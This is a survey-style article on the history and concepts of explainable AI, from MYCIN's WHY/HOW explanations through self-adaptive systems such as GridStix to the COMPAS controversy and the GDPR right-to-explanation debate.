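# Explainable AI since the mid-2010s: from opaque models to self-adapting and cyber-physical systems

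## What explainable AI is, and the two kinds of system it explains

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the outputs and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It took its present form between about 2015 and 2018, when lawmakers and military funders began to demand reasons for the outputs of accurate but unreadable machine-learning models. Most XAI research concerns a single trained model that turns an input into an output, such as a credit application into a yes or a no, or a tissue scan into a diagnosis. A smaller share covers software and machines that monitor their own operation and change it while they run, such as driverless cars and the software that manages data centres. People want explanations from both kinds of system, but those explanations have to draw on different information.

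### Why nobody can read a trained model

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a bank's program refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income, that rule is somewhere in the code, and a clerk can look it up to see why an application failed. With a trained model, nobody writes the rule for refusing a loan. Developers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers over many examples until the outputs are good enough. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

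The most important models of this sort are neural networks. A network passes its input through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. According to Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on interpretability, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and a person cannot follow the exact route from data to output.

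The model would be opaque even if the bank owned every weight and printed them all, because no single weight means "debts too high". Each neuron, a unit that holds one of the intermediate numbers, normally connects to every neuron in the next layer, and OpenAI notes that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) describes explanations as moving between completeness and comprehensibility. A printout of the weights would be a complete account of the calculation but no use to the applicant.

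Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box, because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily follow what happens in between. Many learned models are not opaque. For example, a short decision tree that sorts applicants by a handful of yes-or-no questions fits on an index card.

### The parts of an explanation

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of "explanation" from work on software systems and merges them into one. Under the merged definition, an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to a target group's understanding of some matter, in a given context and with a given goal. The explanation has to suit the group's background knowledge.

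Their running example is a smart coffee machine in a smart home, which residents operate through a phone app or at the machine itself. Bob enters an order at the machine, tries several times and gives up. Later the app notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The thing to be explained (the *explanandum*) is the failed order, and the explainer is the app. Bob is the recipient and represents coffee drinkers; a maintenance worker or a software developer asking about the same failure would need a more technical explanation. The context includes the people involved, the surroundings, the time and the two devices. The goal might be Bob's trust in the machine or fewer delays in making coffee.

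The definition allows the app and the coffee machine to be separate systems, as they are here. Leue and colleagues write $S_E$ for the system that explains and $S_X$ for the system under explanation, and call a system self-explainable when it is explainable and $S_E = S_X$. They also distinguish the context of the explanation from the context of the event, since Bob reads the message at a different time and perhaps in a different room. He receives the explanation at time $t_E$, after the event at time $t_X$, so $t_E > t_X$. If the message had come before the event ($t_E < t_X$), he would not have needed to walk to the kitchen.

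Some earlier definitions required an explanation to *make* its recipient understand, but Leue and colleagues chose the weaker phrase "contributes to" because explaining usually takes several exchanges. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) also allows the recipient to be software, as when one piece of control software sends an explanation to another.

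Later in their paper, Leue and colleagues tighten the definition so that only provably correct information that measurably helps the recipient counts as an explanation. Under this definition, a false account that convinces Bob is not an explanation, but researchers still need a word for such accounts in order to study them. It seems better to keep the looser definition and use a separate term, *faithfulness*, for how closely an explanation reflects what actually produced the output or behaviour. Provable correctness also requires a correct model of the system from which to deduce the explanation. Engineers can plausibly supply one for a coffee machine, but nobody has written one for a network with millions of learned weights.

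### How researchers sort explanations

One dividing line is whether the explanation comes with the model or afterwards. An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough to serve as its own explanation, and developers have to choose it before training, by restricting the training algorithm to readable models. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that somebody applies to a finished model. (Confusingly, Leue and colleagues use "post-hoc" for an explanation that arrives after the event, as Bob's did. In XAI the word normally refers to training.)

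Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the refusal of one applicant. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance by showing how much income matters across all applicants. Methods differ in the access they need. Model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs, so they apply to any model, whereas model-specific methods use the internals of a particular type of model. Finding out which images a given neuron responds to most is model-specific, because it works only on neural networks.

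Permutation feature importance, a technique that Molnar describes, is post-hoc, model-agnostic and global. An analyst shuffles the income column in a sample of past applications, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, then runs the model again and measures how much its error rises. A large rise means that the model relied heavily on income. If the bank instead tells one applicant that the loan would have gone through with 4,000 more in annual income, it is giving a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ for the output to be different. Methods for finding counterfactual explanations can also be post-hoc and model-agnostic, but the result is local.

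The choices are independent in principle, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out, but some combinations are more common in practice. In computational pathology, which applies AI to images of tissue, most methods are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

The boundary around "inherently interpretable" is the shakiest. Linear regression, which predicts by adding up weighted inputs, is the textbook case of a readable model. Yet Molnar observes that if one takes an input $x_j$ with its coefficient $\beta_j$ and subtracts the average effect from the individual one,

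$$\beta_j x_j - \beta_j \bar{x}_j,$$

the result is that input's Shapley value, a way of dividing a prediction among its inputs that people usually file under post-hoc, model-agnostic methods. Size matters as well. A person can look up any one coefficient in a regression with hundreds of inputs, but will hardly grasp the whole. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) complains that the field has no consistent test for inherent explainability and often falls back on knowing it when one sees it. Its own proposal is to break a model into parts, attach to each part a hypothesis about what it does together with checkable evidence, and then recombine the parts into an explanation of the whole. By that standard a large regression may fail where a sparse neural network, one with few connections, could pass. A model of cardiovascular risk in clinical use in New Zealand, PREDICT, does pass.

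The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" cause the most confusion. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found no consensus in the literature on how the two relate. Some writers treat interpretability as the precondition for explainability, arguing that transparent workings make a model's outputs explainable by default. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Still others, especially in surveys and applied work, use the words interchangeably. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) follows another convention, in which interpretability means understanding a model directly and explainability means understanding a black box approximately, through post-hoc methods.

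Beyer and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability more usefully. They suggest that interpretability is passive, because users must make sense of a system's disclosed workings themselves, whereas someone or something has to produce an explanation for a particular audience. On this view, interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works by inspecting it, and explainability is a system's capacity to supply explanations, by itself or through an added component. The short decision tree is highly interpretable even if it never supplies an explanation, while a neural network with a good explanation tool attached has some explainability and very little interpretability. These definitions also apply to machines that contain no trained model, where the geoscience convention is harder to apply.

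### Systems that monitor and change themselves

A self-adaptive system is software that changes its own configuration or behaviour while running to keep meeting its goals. Designers usually split it into a managed system, which does the work that users want done, and a managing system, which observes the managed system and adjusts it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, say that the managed system deals with users' concerns and the managing system with concerns about those concerns. In an online shop, the managed system lets customers place orders, and the managing system deals with whether ordering stays fast enough and what that costs.

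The standard design for the managing part comes from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), which set out IBM's idea of computing systems that manage themselves to meet goals that people set. The design is a loop of four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) around a shared store of knowledge, and is now called MAPE-K after the initials.

*Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) mentions an online service that depends on outside providers and has to stay available. The monitor function collects details such as log entries and events, and organises them into situations that need analysis. It might find that one provider has failed to answer a fifth of all requests in the past ten minutes. The analyse function compares this with the goal, finds that the service is missing it, and evaluates whether to wait, switch to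 another provider, or add a second one. If adding a provider comes out best, the plan function works out the steps, perhaps sending the new provider a little traffic before sending more. The execute function carries them out. IBM's slides *Autonomic Computing* (2004) call the connections through which the manager reads the managed system's state "sensors", and those through which it changes that state "effectors". The functions share knowledge, typically models of the running system. Monitoring then resumes on the changed system.

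Even this small loop can behave in ways that puzzle its owner. The new provider costs money, and Mahdavi Hezavehi warns that adaptations that each serve one goal can together gradually move the system away from others, such as low cost. Someone who asks why the monthly bill has doubled may need the history of a dozen adaptations, even if each was sensible when the system made it.

Many of the systems in this research are also cyber-physical, which means that their software senses and controls physical processes. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards agency NIST, defines them as combining computation, communication, sensing and actuation (the means to move or alter something physical) with physical systems. It adds that their functions are time-sensitive. A correct command to brake, for instance, is of little use half a second late. Such a system typically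 works in a closed loop. A controller at a street junction measures the traffic and changes the lights, which changes the traffic it measures next. NIST also expects behaviour to emerge from the interaction of many parts, as in a traffic jam, where an engineer may not find the cause in any single car's records.

The coffee machine is also a cyber-physical system, because its software makes discrete decisions while water flows continuously in and out of the tank. But a system can be cyber-physical without being self-adaptive, and vice versa. A cheap coffee machine heats and pumps water under a program that never changes. Software that adds servers to a busy website adapts itself but controls no significant physical process. A car that reconfigures its sensing after a camera fails is both cyber-physical and self-adaptive.

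These systems may or may not use trained models. Blumreiter and colleagues note that many cyber-physical systems make decisions without machine learning. Beyer and colleagues, who reviewed 105 studies, distinguish XAI from self-explaining systems on this basis. They describe XAI as dealing with AI models, whereas a self-explaining system explains its own behaviour while it runs, whatever mix of components produced that behaviour, and can sometimes do so without anyone looking inside a black box.

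### Two questions

Suppose a customer asks a bank why it refused a loan. The application is a fixed set of figures, the model has not changed since the decision, and the refusal is a single output. An analyst can run the model again with a higher income and see whether the output changes. But as Zhong points out, such customers also want to know whether the decision was fair and what they could change to get a different one, and a list of the most influential figures on the form may not answer either question.

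Blumreiter and colleagues imagine a passenger in a driverless car asking, "Why are we leaving the highway?" They give three possible answers: there is a traffic jam ahead, the car has reached its destination, or it needs to drive to a gas station. All three look the same from the passenger's seat. To tell them apart, the explainer needs the traffic reports, the route, the fuel level and the car's goal when it left the highway. A neural network may well have recognised the exit sign, but even a perfect explanation of its output would not answer the passenger's question.

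## Explanation before deep learning: expert systems, agents and self-managing software, 1970s to 2014

Some programs could explain their actions to users long before deep learning. The best documented is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics to treat them. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. It contained no trained model, and anyone on the project could read its rules. Its developers still found many of its explanations inadequate, for reasons that had little to do with opacity.

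### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

A MYCIN rule links a few conditions to a conclusion and a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. For example, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*. The program works backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and tries each rule that has a conclusion about the organism's identity. If a condition in a rule is still unknown, MYCIN makes settling it a new goal and uses further rules or asks the physician.

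The program keeps a record of all this, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, call the history tree. Each entry lists a goal, the questions MYCIN asked and the rules it tried for that goal, and the condition that made any rule fail. A subgoal sits below the rule that needed it. The WHY command moves up the tree, and the HOW command moves down.

Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation about a bacterium from a blood culture. After 14 questions, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN restates the question in full, since "why" could mean several things, and displays Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection did not begin in hospital, the rule gives evidence of 0.8 that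 the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The physician types WHY again, which now means "why does the family matter?", and gets Rule 003, which uses the family to work out the identity. The chain so far is

$$\text{hospital-acquired?} \xrightarrow{\text{Rule 037}} \text{family} \xrightarrow{\text{Rule 003}} \text{identity}$$

The physician can also go down the tree. Typing HOW with the number of the oxygen condition brings up Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for an organism that grows with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that grows only without it. Typing HOW for the stain brings up the answer "You said so" and the number of the question where the physician entered the stain.

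MYCIN could translate its rules into English because they were all built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a translation template. A new rule needed no new explanatory text as long as it used the same functions. At the end of a consultation, physicians could also type questions in ordinary English. The program used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 patterns to sort each question by type, and a separate routine answered each type from the history tree or the rules. When one user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the answer was that only Rule 033 could have concluded that the organism was streptococcus, and that rule requires a round organism, whereas this one was a rod.

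### Why the traces disappointed

*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) calls expert systems inherently explainable, because a list of the rules that ran can serve as the explanation. Such a trace is also faithful almost by construction, since a system like MYCIN displays the rules it has just applied. But these traces left out much of what people wanted to know.

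The gaps became obvious when William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason, so typing WHY would not reveal it. Clancey calls the missing material *support* knowledge, which students need even if an experienced physician could perhaps do without it.

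MYCIN also had no record of the *strategy* behind its questions. It settled whether a patient had meningitis before it asked whether the infection was bacterial, because whoever wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order. The rule writer presumably had a reason, but the program could report only the order. In other cases the order had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended on when somebody had typed them in, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number.

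Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were there only to save time. One rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking about alcoholism in children, but in a trace it looks like medical evidence. Clancey uses the term *structure* for the organisation of the subject, which was missing from MYCIN. For example, its knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

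Clancey found two problems with fixing this by writing the missing steps into the rules. First, causal detail has no natural end (the tetracycline explanation soon reaches chemical bonding), so somebody has to decide how much detail will satisfy a given listener. Second, a good causal story may be a poor procedure for diagnosis. Bacteria usually enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms, but a physician often cannot confirm each step and instead infers the route from the diagnosis. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, they often could not.

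Clancey therefore left the rules as they were and wrote a separate program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in that story. For the rule that links alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholics have weaker defences and may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth to the lungs. This is a better explanation for a student than the rule itself, but a less literal account of what MYCIN did, since MYCIN's reasoning did not involve the lungs.

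MYCIN also did not take account of who was asking. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and used measures of complexity and importance to tailor its explanations to the user. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, adds that MYCIN did not keep track of the dialogue, so users had to restate the subject in every question. A simple question could mean four or five things, depending on what the user already knew and what had come before.

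It is harder to judge how much these faults mattered to physicians. The retrospective reports that a survey of 200 physicians put good explanations first among the requirements for a computer consultant. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, cite a ranking of 15 desired abilities in which explaining decisions came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. But these are opinions about what would make a system acceptable, and MYCIN had more basic problems that better explanations would not have fixed. According to Mueller and colleagues, clinics and wards had no computer terminals, staff had to enter all patient data by hand, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

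### Recording strategy and design rationale

Clancey built the successor, NEOMYCIN, with Reed Letsinger. *NEOMYCIN* describes how they took the diagnostic strategy out of the medical rules and stated it separately as meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. One strategy in Clancey's analysis is to look for anything that would widen the range of possible diagnoses. For a patient with meningitis, that means asking about steroids and other things that weaken the immune system, because people with weakened immune systems catch unusual infections. The strategy would apply equally well to another disease.

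This gave the explanation program two ways to answer. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels explain in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* that a concrete explanation refers to the patient at hand, while an abstract one states a general principle that a student can reuse. A concrete answer to "Why ask about steroids?" would mention the patient's meningitis, and an abstract one would describe the search for widening factors. MYCIN could give neither kind of answer, because its strategy existed only in the order of its rules and conditions.

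William Swartout, then at MIT, was working on a program that adjusted doses of digitalis, a heart drug. He observed that programmers need to know the reason for a step while they are writing it, but the reason never gets into the code because the program runs without it. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) had the computer write the program. The system started from an abstract goal and refined it step by step into working code, using a domain model, which held facts about the subject, and domain principles, which prescribed what to do. It saved a record of the whole refinement.

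Suppose the domain model contains the fact that a high calcium level makes digitalis more dangerous, and a principle prescribes checking for anything that makes a drug more dangerous. The program writer combines them into a step that asks for the patient's calcium level. When a physician asks why, XPLAIN can trace the step back to that fact and principle, whereas a plain trace could show only that the dosing procedure asked for the calcium level. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program with this method and judged the resulting explanations superior.

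Both systems depended on work done before the program ran. A tool added to MYCIN afterwards could rephrase its rules but could not recover a strategy or a reason that nobody had recorded. Recording these meant collecting more knowledge, in a field where collecting the rules was already slow.

### Three generations

DARPA, the US military research agency, considered the early systems explainable but ineffective. Mueller and colleagues, who wrote a review for the agency, divide the history into three generations. The first, from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, mostly paraphrased rules. Critics called the assumption that this amounted to explanation the "recap as explanation" myth. The second generation treated explanation as a problem in its own right and tried to adapt it to the user's goals, knowledge and earlier questions. It overlapped with tutoring systems, which had to model what a student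 knew.

The tutoring system SHERLOCK taught technicians to find faults in electronic circuits. Apprentices with three years' experience who trained on it outperformed technicians with ten or more years' experience. The researcher who ran the test credited realistic scenarios and learning by doing, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of explanations.

Interest in explanation declined along with expert systems for about two decades from the early 1990s, a period Mueller and colleagues call the "explainability winter". Work continued in some areas, such as reasoning from past cases and with probabilities. The third generation began in the mid-2010s with machine learning. Mueller and colleagues observe that it resembles the first in trying to show a system's inner workings, but that this is now much harder. MYCIN's rules were easier to explain because they came from experts and already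 meant something in English. Researchers might therefore struggle to match even the explanations that their predecessors dismissed as inadequate in the early 1980s.

The scheme is useful as a rough chronology, but its boundaries are loose. In their review, Mueller and colleagues class explaining why a system did *not* do something as a second-generation theme, but they acknowledge that MYCIN already did it.

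### Simulated pilots and the claim for 1994

During the AI winter, some researchers turned to agents, programs that act in an environment over time instead of giving advice. W. Lewis Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) describes a simulated fighter pilot that could explain its decisions after a flight. To find the reason for a decision, the agent recalled the situation, changed a detail and made the decision again. If removing an enemy aircraft meant that the agent no longer turned, the aircraft was part of the reason for the turn. The method could also show what the agent would have done instead.

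Ten years later, in a 2004 paper, Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso described the explanation system in Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers. The game's simulated soldiers had become so complicated that trainees could not tell why the soldiers acted as they did. Researchers usually credit the paper with introducing the term "explainable AI".

The idea that a program should explain its actions is about two decades older than Johnson's 1994 agent, to which some accounts date it. MYCIN's first journal article, in 1973, described a command called RULE, which displayed in English the rule behind a question. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main developer, had first added the command for debugging, when it displayed the rule in programming code. In the same year, G. Anthony Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, wrote that a program for experts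 must be able to explain its actions in terms a physician can understand. The second MYCIN article, in 1975, made explanation a main topic, and by then Randall Davis had replaced RULE with WHY and added HOW. MYCIN's developers could not recall exactly when the idea had first come up, but it was in print by 1973.

Mueller and colleagues list both Johnson and van Lent among those who applied expert-system methods to agents, and van Lent's paper cites medical expert systems as the precedent. The 1994 date is easier to defend as an early date for something narrower, an agent that finds the reasons for its own past actions by experimenting on them. MYCIN, by contrast, looked up its reasons in a record, which worked because each step was a readable rule.

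### Self-managing software

Self-managing software has a separate history. In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain, and proposed that they manage themselves, an idea it called autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess turned this into a research programme in their 2003 paper, the source of the MAPE-K loop. Systems were to configure themselves, optimise their own performance, repair faults and protect themselves from attack.

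Self-managing software was meant to relieve people of detail, so explaining the details was not an obvious priority. *Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) reviewed 293 papers from 1990 to 2020. Of the 105 that mainly contributed new technology, 81% described a closed loop and only 18% kept a human in the loop. The review's tables show quantitative tests, case studies and comparisons, but no evaluations with people in any category of paper.

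In *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* (2012), Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues argued that self-adaptive systems would need to explain themselves. They started from the problem that such a system may surprise its own developers, because its behaviour emerges from conditions they did not fully know. Customers may then stop trusting the system, and developers cannot tell whether the behaviour is a fault. Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues believed they were the first to discuss self-explanation for self-adaptive software. Their discussion of earlier work covers compilers, mathematical proofs and NASA's code generators, but not MYCIN or XPLAIN.

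Not every adaptation causes this problem. If developers know all the conditions that a system will meet, they can specify a configuration for each one, and the system's behaviour should be predictable. Bencomo and colleagues are interested in cases where developers know that they lack some fact. They have to assume something, but can let the system check the assumption while it runs and change course if it turns out to be false. (They leave aside changes that nobody could have anticipated.) They sum up an explanation as

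$$\text{why} = \{\text{what}, \text{how}, \text{history}\}$$

where *what* is the behaviour that somebody observed, *how* is the way the system was meeting its requirements, and *history* is the record of its adaptations.

### Explaining a robot by its requirements

Their introductory example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to keep a flat clean. It can clean at night, when electricity is cheap but residents might trip over it, or when the flat is empty, which is safer but may cost more. A goal model is a diagram of a system's goals, the alternative ways to achieve each one, and how each alternative affects softer aims such as low cost and safety. In this example, each alternative helps one aim and hurts the other, so neither is clearly better.

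The developers resolve the deadlock by assuming that there is no tripping hazard, an assumption that Bencomo and colleagues call a claim. The robot cannot observe this directly, so the developers break the claim down into smaller ones that its sensors can check, namely that the light level stays constant and that nothing bumps into the robot. If somebody turns on a light, the claim about the light level becomes false, and so does the claim that there is no tripping hazard. The robot then re-evaluates the goal model and switches to cleaning when the flat is empty.

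Some time later the owners complain about the electricity bill. The robot could explain that it has to avoid tripping people and that the owners keep getting up at night and turning on the lights. The owners understand the cost but still dislike it, so they ask the developers to make the robot slower to give up on night cleaning. The developers consult its history, find that lights come on more often than they had expected, and change the software so that the robot tries again the following night before switching. Bencomo and colleagues admit that a developer could have worked this out from ordinary logs in such a simple case. They expect the advantage to come from explanations that support staff and owners can use without a developer.

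The more serious test case was GridStix, a network of sensors that predicted floods. Its installation on the River Ribble in England had 14 battery-powered nodes with solar panels, which passed data from one to the next until it reached a gateway. The nodes could communicate by WiFi or Bluetooth. In the laboratory, WiFi had kept the network connected when nodes failed but used more power. Developers therefore gave priority to saving energy while the river was quiet, and chose WiFi for high water and floods, on the claim that Bluetooth was too risky. They knew that laboratory results might not hold on a river bank with rain and trees, so they let the system check the claim. In simplified form, the claim $R$ that Bluetooth is too risky holds when

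$$R \iff (A_1 \lor A_2) \land (B_2 \lor \lnot B_3)$$

Here $A_1$ means that the water is above a safe level, and $A_2$ means that it soon will be. $B_2$ means that Bluetooth breaks up the network more than WiFi does, and $B_3$ means that there is enough data to judge. The last term, $\lnot B_3$, makes the system cautious. It is true while data is scarce, so the second bracket then holds regardless of the measurements.

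The Ribble network had closed by then, so Bencomo and colleagues used a simulator built from several months of its data. They compared the original GridStix with a version that checked its claims, testing both under different levels of cloud cover over the solar panels and averaging three runs. Above about 40% cloud, checking claims made no difference. At 30%, the network lasted about 250 hours with checking, instead of 180 without it.

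The history showed that the system had switched from WiFi to Bluetooth during high water and floods. Nobody had specified this, so an operator might well wonder why it happened. Monitoring over a long enough period to count showed that Bluetooth had not broken up the network more than WiFi. So $B_2$ was false and $B_3$ true, the claim $R$ failed, and the goal model now favoured Bluetooth because it used less power.

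The experiment is good evidence that the models can support such an explanation, but the 70 extra hours measure the adaptation, not the explanation. Nobody tested whether an operator would understand the explanation, or find the cause faster with it than with logs. In the 2012 paper, the researchers also put the account together themselves from the models and the history. Welsh, Bencomo and colleagues (2014), in *Self-explanation in adaptive systems based on runtime goal-based models*, later derived explanations from the models in a specialised computer language.

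Like XPLAIN, the approach preserves the designers' reasoning. But XPLAIN used its record only to explain, while GridStix also used its goal model to choose its next configuration, so an explanation from that model has a good chance of being faithful. Whether the explanation is also complete depends on the developers, who had to define in advance every alternative the system could choose. If the system found a new service while running and started to use it, a person or program would have to add that service to the goal model before an explanation could mention it. Bencomo and colleagues left that problem to further research, and later designers of self-explaining systems also had to deal with it.

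## Why explanation became a research priority: opaque models, law and defence funding

In 2012, the year Bencomo and colleagues published their work on self-explaining software, a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained the Toronto network's 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs, but nobody could tell from those weights how the network distinguished a leopard from a jaguar.

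Other groups soon adopted deep learning, and within about five years explanation was an active research topic again. The revival is usually attributed to opaque models, public disputes over automated decisions, European law and US military funding. These arrived at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Accurate models that nobody could read

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, are the least accurate. Their graph of this trade-off puts deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other, but it is "notional", meaning that the positions are not measurements. Deep learning did have a large accuracy advantage on photographs. For tables of facts about people, such as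 loan applications, researchers later disputed whether there is much of a trade-off at all.

Opaque models also predate 2012. Support vector machines and random forests, both on Gunning and Aha's list, were already in wide use by then, and Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had published a method in 2010 for explaining the individual predictions of any classifier.

Some researchers gave deep learning's success as their reason for seeking explanations. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, opens by noting that such networks performed impressively on ImageNet, but that nobody clearly understood why or how to improve them. Zeiler and Fergus then used pictures of the network's inner layers to find and correct faults in the Toronto design. This developer's motive accounts for the wish to look inside networks, but much less for the idea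 that a borrower or a defendant should get an explanation.

### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

That idea got much of its publicity from COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Sold by a company then called Northpointe, it scores each defendant from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire and criminal records. In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues published *Machine Bias* for the news organisation ProPublica. *Machine Bias* compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score.

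Northpointe replied that its scores meant much the same thing for both groups. About 63% of black defendants with a medium or high score did go on to reoffend, and so did about 59% of white defendants. Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the quantities are connected:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

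FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, which is ProPublica's measure. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, which is Northpointe's measure. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends. In the Broward data, $p$ was 0.514 for black defendants and 0.394 for white defendants. With FNRs of 0.28 and 0.477 respectively, the formula gives FPRs of about 0.45 and 0.24, close to what ProPublica found. If two groups differ in $p$, an imperfect tool cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR for both.

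ProPublica found the disparity by comparing COMPAS scores with outcomes, without access to the system's internal workings. An explanation of any one defendant's score would not have revealed it.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk, and the judge cited them in sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process because Northpointe treated the scoring method as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate.

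In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without his COMPAS risk score. But the court barred judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that include a score to warn the judge, among other things, that the tool's developer does not disclose how it weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017.

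The Loomis case became a standard example of the harm that opaque AI can do, but it is a poor match for the problem researchers were working on. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the COMPAS score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and a few scales for matters such as past violence, and only the weights were secret. A clerk who had the weights could have calculated the score by hand, so Loomis needed disclosure, not a technique for interpreting neural networks. Later accounts often omit this distinction. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, for example, illustrates the black-box problem with a judge who relies on a deep-learning prediction of reoffending. COMPAS probably did a lot to make explanation a public cause, but it is weaker evidence that courts needed the methods researchers later built.

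### Did European law create a right to explanation?

Laws that require reasons for automated decisions are much older than the revival. American lenders that refuse credit must state the specific principal reasons, and failing to reach the lender's qualifying score does not count as one. They usually comply by listing up to four standard reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the credit limit. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive gave people access to the logic of certain automated decisions. Neither law started a research field. When a lender's scorecard adds up points, it is easy to find the items that lost an applicant the most points.

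When the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, a different generation of models was in use. The regulation has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Explanation is mentioned in recital 71 rather than in Article 22, and recitals, which are part of the preamble, guide interpretation but are not binding. Articles 13, 14 and 15 are binding and require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

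Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in a 2016 paper, *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, that the regulation would in effect create such a right. They suggested that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's input features relate to its predictions. They saw the regulation as a difficulty for industry and an opportunity for computer scientists.

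Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied within months in a paper, arguing that the GDPR contains no such right. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. Legislators had considered putting a right to the second kind of explanation in the binding text but moved it to the recital, apparently on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 lets people ask later, but it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so Wachter and colleagues read it, like Articles 13 and 14, as covering how the system works in general. They also pointed out that few decisions are *solely* automated. If a bank employee glances at the score before refusing a loan, Article 22 might not apply.

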